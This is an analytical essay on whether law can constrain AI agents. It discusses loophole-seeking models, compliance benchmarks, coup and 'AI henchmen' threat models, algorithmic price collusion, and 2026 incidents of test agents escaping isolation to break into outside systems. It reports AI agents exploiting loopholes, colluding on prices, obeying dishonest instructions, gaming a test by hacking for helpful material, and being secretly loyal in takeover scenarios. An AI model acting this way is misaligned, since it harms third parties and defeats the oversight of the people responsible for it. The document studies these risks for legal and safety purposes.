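Courts have dealt with clever readings of statutes before by using purposive interpretation, which means reading a provision in the light of what the legislature was trying to achieve. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer set up a company that existed for less than a week so that she could pass shares to herself as part of a "reorganisation" and pay less tax. She had followed the steps in the statute, but the US Supreme Court held that this was not the kind of transaction the statute was meant to cover.

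Some legislatures have written a similar idea into general anti-avoidance rules. Britain's 2013 rule lets the tax authority cancel the tax benefit of arrangements that no one could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Courts can also apply a different law to conduct that exploits a loophole. Some drug makers paid generic competitors to settle patent cases and stay out of the market, which no federal statute specifically banned. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that competition law could apply to these payments. Competition law is harder to apply to pricing software that keeps prices high without any agreement between sellers.

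These methods are better suited to an optimising opponent than repeated amendment is. When Liu and colleagues extended five simulations to 100 rounds of new rules, the model kept finding loopholes. Many of the new rules blocked only the visible form of a scheme, so the model could adopt a rule's language in later plans and keep the same mechanism. A court that considers a rule's purpose can reject the mechanism itself. The simulations did not include such a court, so they do not show how well this would work.

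A court's power to reject a scheme does not always make a loophole unprofitable. If the court rejects the scheme with probability q and only takes back the gain G, the scheme is worth (1 − q) × G on average, before legal fees. That is positive unless rejection is certain. If the court adds a penalty P, the scheme becomes unprofitable on average when q × P is greater than (1 − q) × G. With an even chance of rejection, the penalty has to exceed the gain.

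Heavy penalties for defeating a law's purpose create a problem, because people need to know in advance what the law forbids. Fuller's list requires rules to be public and intelligible, and courts are rightly reluctant to punish someone for conduct that the words of a statute allowed. The objection seems weaker when a public agency is looking for loopholes, because it can hardly complain that a court has held it to the purpose for which Parliament gave it a power.

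It would be better if the agent declined to use the loophole in the first place, as Kolt hopes an agent with Hart's internal point of view might. But when Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it identified only 37 per cent of them as exploitative.

### Other tests of legal compliance

Other researchers have measured how well agents obey the law across a wider range of tasks. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned data protection laws, the EU's AI Act and technical security standards into 847 rules and generated 4,128 office scenarios from them. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, records each step an agent takes and checks it against the rules. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 600 harmless requests, across six areas of EU law, that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. *Copyright-Bench*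 (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked agents to choose a picture for a website, a product or a pitch to investors from a set in which half were free to use and half belonged to a commercial library.

| Benchmark | Models | Result in ordinary conditions | Result in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-Bench (Zhao and colleagues) | 12, mostly older | 94–99% compliance (six models) | 18–52% when a superior makes an urgent demand |
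| EU-Agent-Bench (Lichkovski and colleagues) | 7, from 2025 | 38–55% of runs lawful | Little change when the prompt includes the legal text (one model) |
| Copyright-Bench (Hui and colleagues) | 11, from 2024 and 2025 | 50–62% of choices lawful | 75–90% when the prompt asks for respect for copyright |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues gave every agent a charter of legal and security duties and scored the share of rules it kept. Lichkovski and colleagues counted a whole run as unlawful if any part of the action was unlawful. An agent that keeps each of ten rules 97 per cent of the time will keep all ten in only about 74 per cent of runs, if its mistakes are independent. Some of the rules in MAC-Bench are professional standards rather than law. In EU-Agent-Bench, the researchers had to discard runs in which the agent did not use the necessary tool,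 leaving only about 30 per cent of runs in the worst category.

Copyright-Bench suggests that many agents often fail to consider the law at all, so they treat it neither as a limit nor as a cost. The researchers matched the free and protected pictures so that nobody could tell them apart by looking, and an agent choosing at random would pick a protected one half the time. The models did so in 38 to 50 per cent of runs, so the weakest did no better than chance. When Hui and colleagues examined 100 of these violations, they found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the file that stated who owned the picture, so a fine could not have deterred it. The agent recognised the problem and put the user's wishes first in only about 10.

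In the same test, people did not do much better than the models when nobody mentioned copyright. The 176 participants chose a protected picture about 36 per cent of the time. After a reminder, they did so between zero and 7 per cent of the time, while the models still did so in 10 to 25 per cent of runs. The human figures are rough, since only about 15 people seem to have taken part in each combination of task and prompt.

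When the user told the models not to worry about licences, every proprietary model chose fewer protected pictures than when the user didn't mention licences. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, fell from 38 to 20 per cent on the website task. Every open-weight model chose more, up to 67 per cent, and so did the people. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning licences at all may have prompted the proprietary models to take copyright into account.

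MAC-Bench adds that compliance also depends on how an organisation arranges its agents. With GPT-4o under strong pressure, a single agent scored 72.1 per cent on compliance, while a hierarchy of agents that divided the work scored 38.5 but finished more of its tasks. Zhao and colleagues think responsibility became diffuse, with each agent attending to its own part and none checking the whole against the rules. Large human bureaucracies have the same weakness. Splitting a decision among agents therefore provides a second opinion only if one of them has the job of objecting.

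### What records of real use could show

All these results come from tests, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises one. Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making their prompts look like ordinary workplace chat. Records of agents doing real work would be better evidence, provided that they showed the options an agent had as well as the one it chose. Researchers could then compare the rate of unlawful choices with the amount that each breach would have gained:

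- If the agent treats the law as a limit, breaches should stay rare however large the gain.
- If it treats the law as a cost, breaches should be rare while the gain is below the expected fine and common above it. Raising the fine should move the point at which they begin.
- If it overlooks the law, the size of the fine should make little difference, but a reminder of the rule should.

A change in the law could supply the comparison. Suppose that two neighbouring states impose the same fine for using uncertified suppliers, and one of them doubles it. If agents running on the same model begin to comply only in that state, they are probably responding to the higher fine. Researchers would also need to see the agents' instructions, because the owners may have rewritten them when the fine went up. In that case the higher fine would have influenced the owners, and the agents might only have followed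 their instructions.

The sample would also have to be large. If an agent breaks the law once in every 1,000 decisions, about three-quarters of samples of 300 decisions would contain no breaches. Independent lawyers should check choices that appear lawful as well as suspicious ones, since an agent that overlooks a rule will not flag its own breach of it.

To study loopholes, researchers could test whether agents give up similar schemes or merely change the details after a court rejects one for defeating a statute's purpose. An agent that dropped similar schemes before a new rule banned them would be showing something like respect for the law's purpose, though it might also be predicting that the court would reject the next scheme.

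For public power, the most informative records would show how agents responded to unlawful instructions. If they refused at the same rate whether the instruction came from a junior clerk or a minister, and whether or not anyone was likely to find out, the law would be acting as a limit on the people giving the orders. To collect this evidence without waiting for a scandal, an agency could have an independent auditor place a few unlawful instructions among the real ones and block any resulting payment or letter.

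## Whether law can restrain rulers who no longer need people to carry out orders

An independent auditor can test an agency's AI agents with unlawful instructions only if the government allows the test. A ruler who intends to give such instructions would probably forbid it. Until now, such a ruler has needed people to carry out the orders, and some might refuse. Several writers fear that obedient AI agents will remove that obstacle, and that courts will then have little power to restrain whoever controls the agents.

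### The argument from refusal

The argument has four steps:

1. A ruler can do very little alone. Even the arrest of one opponent takes police officers, jailers and clerks.
2. Some of these people will refuse an unlawful order, or report it.
3. Courts rely on them. Judges command no troops, so a judgment against the government takes effect only if officials obey it when their superiors would rather they did not.
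4. AI agents that obey whoever controls them could do the same work without refusing. A ruler with enough of them could ignore the courts.

The third step dates back at least to 1788, when Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary depends on the executive even to carry out its judgments. The fourth comes from O'Keefe and colleagues, who describe "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever this serves their principal. They point out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator today would need the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants. Workers outside the government could also make a coup harder by refusing to go to work.

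Their main example is set in 2032. A president who is losing her re-election campaign uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military AI agents to kill her rival. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers, and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board.

The story adapts a hypothetical from *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot charge a president for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, asked what would happen if a president ordered the navy's commandos to assassinate a rival. Even if the president were immune, human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and, unlike AI agents, could go to prison if they obeyed.

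Less dramatic abuses seem more likely. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents at the American tax authority pick the government's political opponents for audit and leave no record of a deliberate choice. An opponent who sued would have little evidence. An injunction might not help much either. If a court ordered the head of the agency to keep the agents within the law, an AI henchman would look for ways to serve him without putting him at risk of punishment for contempt.

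Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument furthest in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think armies in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. A leader with robot soldiers would not need to persuade anyone to join him. He would not have to automate the whole army either, because coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

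A democracy might deploy such robots without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a military trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which should prevail when the two conflict, then deploys them in a hurry because a rival power is threatening war. In another, the head of an AI company builds systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to him. All this assumes AI far more capable than anything available in 2025, including robots able to replace soldiers.

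### How often people refuse

Nobody knows how often people refuse unlawful orders. Many refusals leave no record, and rulers presumably avoid giving orders they expect people to refuse. The well-documented cases show that refusal can work, though it often fails.

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused and left office. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening, and a federal court later ruled the dismissal illegal. The two refusals still helped cause a public outcry, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

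Soldiers have sometimes helped to stop an abuse of power by refusing orders. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But when Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese army imprisoned him and sent the troops in under other officers.

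The record of compliance is much worse. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted. The historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped, and that the rest went on shooting.

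In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested obedience by telling volunteers to give a stranger what appeared to be increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the maximum. When two other supposed volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 reached the maximum. But when someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Some later researchers doubt that all the volunteers thought the shocks were real, though this would not easily explain the differences between the versions.

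Most officials are more like the participants who assisted in Milgram's experiments than those who pressed the switch, because a bureaucracy divides its work into small parts. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though government lawyers had warned about it before it began. The second step of the argument is therefore weaker than it sounds, since most people comply and a ruler can often replace those who don't. Refusal matters most when the ruler cannot quickly find a substitute, or when the refusal alerts people outside the government.

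### Many hands and many copies

Even rare refusals can matter if an order needs many people. Suppose that it needs n people and that each refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that nobody refuses is about 8 per cent when the order needs 50 people. If software does most of the work and the order needs only five people, that chance rises to 77 per cent. So automation can help a ruler before it replaces everyone.

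The formula is crude. Milgram's volunteers influenced one another, and Bork's conduct shows that one refusal, or even two, may not stop an order. But the formula does illustrate a difference between people and software. Fifty copies of the same model will mostly respond to the same order in the same way, so for this purpose they count as little more than one person.

Replacing officials with copies of one model could help or harm the rule of law. If the model is obedient, a ruler need not worry that one of the copies will refuse. If the model refuses, he cannot turn to one official after another until someone complies, as Nixon did before Bork carried out his order. But he can reword the order and try again, perhaps with copies that have no memory of the first attempt. Richardson, by contrast, remembered what Nixon had asked him to do and could tell others. The ruler may also be able to replace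 the model or have it retrained. The power to refuse, which used to be spread across a workforce, then belongs largely to whoever chooses and trains the model.

### Whether machines are more obedient than people

In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does. Kolt, who quotes him, thinks this was true until recently, when AI agents began to pursue complex goals on their own. Such an agent might disobey, but it might also follow instructions that a person would refuse.

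Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared people and models directly. In one task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported, so lying could earn them more. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone or something else to report the rolls. They gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned more if they complied, and to four language models. A second task concerned tax evasion, in which a 35 per cent tax on earnings went to the Red Cross.

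People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. In a follow-up with the die task, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, and the other three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied 98 per cent of the time.

Köbis and colleagues then added warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die task, but the other three models still usually cheated. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting the die rolls and came right after the user's instructions. That is a poor safeguard against a ruler, because the ruler giving the order is also the person best placed to add such a prohibition to it.

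The experiment differed from government work in several ways. The stakes were small, since nobody could lose a job or go to prison, and cheating meant misreporting a number rather than committing a crime. The human agents were also strangers to whoever instructed them. Milgram's volunteers, who had an authority figure in the room, obeyed far more often, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily officials would refuse a superior. All four models are also now old. The results show that models can be much more compliant than people, but they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would carry out an unlawful order.

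Two of the other studies by Köbis and colleagues concern the people who give the orders. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write a rule for what a machine should report for each number. When they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. Participants were apparently more willing to choose a goal that would lead the machine to report falsely than to lie themselves or write a false report into a rule.

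Both the argument from refusal and the proposal to build agents that refuse depend on somebody giving an order that a subordinate can recognise as unlawful. A minister who tells a system to recover as much money as possible has given no such order. To refuse, an agent would have to detect that its own methods were illegal, and the minister could truthfully say that he never asked for them.

### How much official work AI agents do

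The fourth step also requires governments to hand the work over to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues cite two early signs that governments intend to do so. In February 2025, an American official following Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive told the *Washington Post* that its end goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines". A month later, the *Guardian* reported that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, would announce that AI should take over some of civil servants' work. Both reports are evidence of ambition, but neither describes an AI agent exercising coercive power.

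A dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic gives some evidence of how officials actually use AI. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and had developed Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that summarises the court record, reports that Claude had refused some requests concerning threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Officials were therefore giving a model some of the work of intelligence analysts. That is far from having an agent run a prison or command troops, so on this evidence the fourth step is still a forecast.

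Legal limits on AI are weakest in military and national security uses, where the danger is greatest. The EU's AI Act excludes these uses. In the United States, a defence department directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its own directive. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to keep people overseeing it, but exempted national security systems.

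O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to use its control of public money. It could fund AI agents for surveillance, prosecution, policing and prisons only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. They think this condition would be constitutional but expect a challenge, because presidents claim the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch and could object to agents that interpret it differently.

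### A supplier that said no

One reply to the argument is that automation still needs people. Engineers have to train the models and keep the data centres running, and their employers can refuse to supply a government they distrust. The Anthropic dispute is a partial test of this reply.

Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that President Trump then ordered all federal agencies, in February 2026, to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, head of the defence department, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and required military contractors to cut commercial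 ties with it.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this designation was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two courts applied different statutes. According to PJ Media, the statute in the California case mainly concerns malicious sabotage, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" able to deny or disrupt the use of a system. The California ruling was apparently still in force at the end of September.

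A supplier can therefore refuse, even publicly, which a frightened clerk may not dare to do. But a government can exclude that supplier and look for a more willing one, much as Nixon turned to Bork after others refused. Suppliers can create a real obstacle by refusing only if there are few of them and they refuse the same things.

The Pentagon was asking for lawful uses only and Anthropic wanted stricter limits than the law sets, so the dispute was not about an unlawful order. Even so, the appeals court's reasoning could be used against agents designed to refuse unlawful orders. The majority accepted that it is a security risk if commanders cannot be sure a model will perform a lawful task when they need it. Any agent that can refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse a lawful one by mistake, so a department could make the same complaint about it. The complaint would be weaker if Congress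 had required the agent to be able to refuse unlawful orders.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed the August ruling. But in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he argues that people's protection from surveillance should not depend on private negotiations between the military and a company, and that Congress should legislate. This seems right whatever one thinks of Anthropic's terms, because a contract clause is not a public, general rule and the company can drop it at the next renewal.

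### Records instead of witnesses

Machines may also be easier to investigate than people. A minister can give a loyal officer an unlawful order in person, leaving no record, whereas an order to an AI agent normally passes through a computer that can store it. Köbis and colleagues mention this as one reason delegation to machines might not increase wrongdoing as much as they fear. If the system automatically sent a copy of every order to a court or an independent inspector, an investigation would depend less on an insider willing to speak up.

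But whoever runs the system may be able to switch the log off, and a log of the tax audits that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine might contain nothing incriminating. Records are also useful only afterwards, when a ruler whose coup has succeeded need not worry about what an inspector finds. They could substitute for an official who reports an unlawful order, but not for one who refuses to carry it out.

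### Who decides when a machine should refuse

An AI agent meant to restrain its government needs someone else to interpret the law for it. If the developer does this, a private company gains a veto over elected politicians. The obvious alternative is for courts to provide the interpretation.

Forethought warns against making AI agents defer to courts completely. If a supreme court announced that it was taking over the legislature and the executive, soldiers and civil servants would probably ignore it, so human disobedience restrains judges as well as presidents. AI agents that treated every judgment as final would obey, which would let the judges stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that agents might instead predict what a committee of interpreters would say if its members were acting in good faith, but they admit that this is not well defined.

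Their proposals for dividing control are more practical. Officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would still have to persuade human subordinates. Large operations could require approval from several people, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones. Governments could buy from several suppliers whose systems do not all rely on the same AI developer, so one secretly disloyal model would not be enough for a coup.

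These measures deliberately restore some of the need for people that automation removes. They seem a better way to restrain rulers than relying on any model's judgement of the law, because they would still work if the model were wrong about the law or only pretending to respect it. A determined leader could abolish many of them, as the report concedes, but doing so would at least warn people.

A government could also keep people in the jobs that are most dangerous to automate, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt this would last if foreign rivals automated their own governments. They also think governments may need AI agents to supervise private AI agents.

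### What would settle the matter

Researchers could repeat the comparison between people and models using serving officials and current AI agents in simulations of government work. A superior would give both groups the same unlawful orders, sometimes explicitly and sometimes as a target that only an unlawful method could meet. The study should record reports of the orders as well as refusals. If officials rarely refused or reported them, replacing officials with agents would remove less of a safeguard than the argument implies.

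A legislature could also require the government to publish how many people must act before each coercive power, such as freezing a bank account or detaining a migrant, takes effect. The government would also have to publish how many of those people know enough to recognise an unlawful order and can stop it. A fall from thirty people to two, both appointed by the minister, would be evidence that the fourth step was happening for that power. If the number held steady as agents took over the paperwork, the fear would be premature.

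The most direct test would be a simulation, run by an independent body, in which a court orders an agency's AI agents to release a detainee and the minister tells them to ignore the court. If the agents released the detainee, they would be doing what the rule of law has always needed officials to do. If they obeyed the minister, the detainee's freedom would depend on whether any person still working at the detention centre was able and willing to open the door.

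## Whether law can assign responsibility without a human agreement or intention

If a minister tells AI agents to ignore a court, a prosecutor can try to prove that the minister gave the order, but many systems cause harm without any such order. Competition law mostly punishes sellers for agreeing on prices, and hacking law mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A system told only to raise profits or finish a test can do the same damage without anyone agreeing to it or intending it.

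When software makes a decision, courts can sometimes look for the required mental state in the person who programmed it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's highest court had to decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake. The majority considered what the programmer had known, mainly when he wrote the code. This approach makes sense for coded rules, but someone who trains a learned model often cannot predict what it will do, so a court may learn very little from her state of mind.

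Many laws do not depend on anyone's intentions. A manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a defective kettle, even if it intended no harm. Responsibility is hardest to assign where legislatures and judges have required an agreement or an intention, and economists have studied the result longest in pricing.

### How separate programs learn to keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each can charge a high or a low price. Their daily profits are:

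- both high: €1,000 each
- both low: €600 each
- one low, one high: €1,400 for the cheaper station and €200 for the other

If they set prices only once, each station does better by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But they set prices every day. Suppose each station's program responds to a price cut by charging the low price for the next three days. A station that cuts its price gains €400 on the first day and loses €400 on each of the following three, ending up €800 worse off. A program that experiments with prices and records its profits can learn to stop cutting without the two owners ever speaking, which economists call tacit collusion.

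Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested the idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market with no way to communicate, and measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards what a single monopolist would earn:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

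In the petrol example, a station earning €920 a day would score (920 − 600) ÷ (1,000 − 600), or 80 per cent. With two sellers, the programs typically scored between 70 and 90 per cent. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

But they learned slowly, taking about 850,000 rounds on average in one representative experiment. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years. A program that changed them every minute would need about 19 months, and demand and costs would be unlikely to stay constant for that long.

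*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), by Stephanie Assad and three colleagues, provided evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. The researchers did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one seemed to have adopted the software. If both seemed to have adopted it, margins rose by 28 per cent, but the rise began only about a year later. The delay is consistent with the programs slowly learning to avoid price wars. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, because the researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not see how it worked.

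Language models need much less practice to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high they went. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units. The agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars.

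Models newer than GPT-4 may coordinate openly if they can send messages. In early 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had several AI agents run competing vending machines in a simulation, and Claude Opus 4.6 arranged common prices with its competitors. In a real market, those messages would be useful evidence, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that an arrangement between the agents counts as an agreement between their owners.

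### Why competition law asks for an agreement

The main American statute on price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers who merely watch one another and keep their prices high do not break it. The statute clearly applies when people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan. In 2015 an online seller of posters, David Topkins, pleaded guilty to agreeing with competitors to use algorithms that coordinated their prices on Amazon.

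Judges had a practical reason for leaving tacit collusion alone, since no sensible manager could obey an order to set prices without regard to how competitors were likely to react. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could issue such an order.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington argued that the law should treat pricing algorithms differently from human managers because a program's strategy can be tested. Courts look for evidence that competitors talked because nobody can observe whether a manager plans to punish price cuts. With a program, investigators can enter invented prices and see how it responds. Harrington proposed prohibiting algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing competitors' behaviour. The hard part would be distinguishing punishment from ordinary price matching, which can look the same for a day or two and often benefits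 customers. Still, the old reason for requiring an agreement is clearly weaker when software sets the price.

### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. Landlords gave the company private data about their leases, which it used to advise their competitors. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). North Carolina's attorney general later alleged that landlords had used RealPage to set the rents of about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the areas around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

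In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main class action go ahead. He thought the best evidence of an agreement was that each landlord had given RealPage confidential data, knowing that its competitors had to do the same and that RealPage would use all the data to advise them. Hotel guests in Las Vegas had no comparable evidence when they sued hotels that had licensed pricing software from one company. An appeals court rejected their claim in August 2025. They had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and by then they no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another.

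The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, and a federal judge approved their settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, RealPage must stop using confidential, non-public information to help landlords set rents, but admits no wrongdoing. The department's own summary of the proposed settlement described a slightly narrower restriction, which would let RealPage train its models on private data at least a year old.

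In October 2026 the Tennessee court approved the renters' settlements. They total $359,925,000 and cover anyone who rented in a building licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to a notice from the renters' lawyers (Scott+Scott (2026)). The landlords and RealPage deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the same notice. Several governments have pursued landlords separately. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, paid $7 million to a group of states, and the District of Columbia obtained $9.3 million from two others (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). North Carolina's case was still going when the federal settlement took effect.

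Four years of litigation have produced payments and restrictions on data, but no final ruling on whether landlords who followed the same software had made an illegal agreement. The restrictions would not stop a program that learned only from published rents.

### What the 2025 laws forbid

Two states changed their statutes during these cases. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. Lawsuits are easier to start under the law because a claimant no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the sellers.

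New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rents. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses information from two or more landlords and recommends prices or other terms. The state does not have to prove that the landlords agreed.

| Rule | Is an agreement necessary? | Would it cover separate programs that learn to keep prices high? |
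|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Yes | No |
| California, agreements | Yes, though it is easier to allege | No |
| California, coercion | No, but someone must coerce another business | No |
| New York, rents | No, but the landlord must act knowingly or recklessly | Unclear, if each program collects several landlords' rents |

New York has moved furthest from requiring an agreement, though only for housing. Under its law, liability depends on what landlords knew about their software rather than what they said to one another, and that knowledge is usually easier to prove. Neither state has tried to prohibit what Calvano's programs did. If two shops buy different programs and each program learns from the other shop's advertised prices, the shops can probably keep their prices high without breaking either law.

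### AI agents in other people's computers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its agents got out of a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Investigators at Hugging Face think the agents were looking for material that would help them do well in the test. Nobody had told the agents to go there. OpenAI did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026).

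Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, so they may have mistaken real systems for part of the test. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government website that held health information.

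The full number of incidents is uncertain. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public when the state sued, and cautions that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

Most of the legal response has come from the states:

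| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| August | A coalition of 15 states | Answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack |
| By September | Senator Josh Hawley | A congressional investigation |
| End of September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | An order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems |
| Around the start of October | Florida's attorney general | A temporary ban on new OpenAI models without safeguards approved by a third party |
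| 16 November | California's attorney general | Changes to OpenAI's testing, surrender of profits and civil penalties |

City & State PA (2026) gives the size of the coalition. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports the Florida request, along with demands about children's use of ChatGPT and how OpenAI advertises it. That wider scope may explain why Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls California's lawsuit the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

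Federal prosecutors have done much less. In September the FBI had not announced any investigation. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reported that the bureau's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that it would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported that nobody had filed criminal charges against OpenAI by 13 October. As of mid-November, no court had tested California's allegations or granted the fines and court orders it wants.

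### Whose intention counts as hacking

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the July attack would make it read like an indictment that already contained a confession. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes him alongside several lawyers who doubt that prosecutors could use existing law.

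An American company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of her work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face under those conditions, courts would have attributed her intention to the company. Courts do not recognise intentions in software, so they cannot attribute them to its owner in the same way. This is one reason some scholars want to place legal duties on AI agents themselves.

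When no employee is involved, prosecutors have to find the intention elsewhere in the company. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, mostly applies only to a person who knowingly or intentionally enters a computer without authority. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the statute as it stands.

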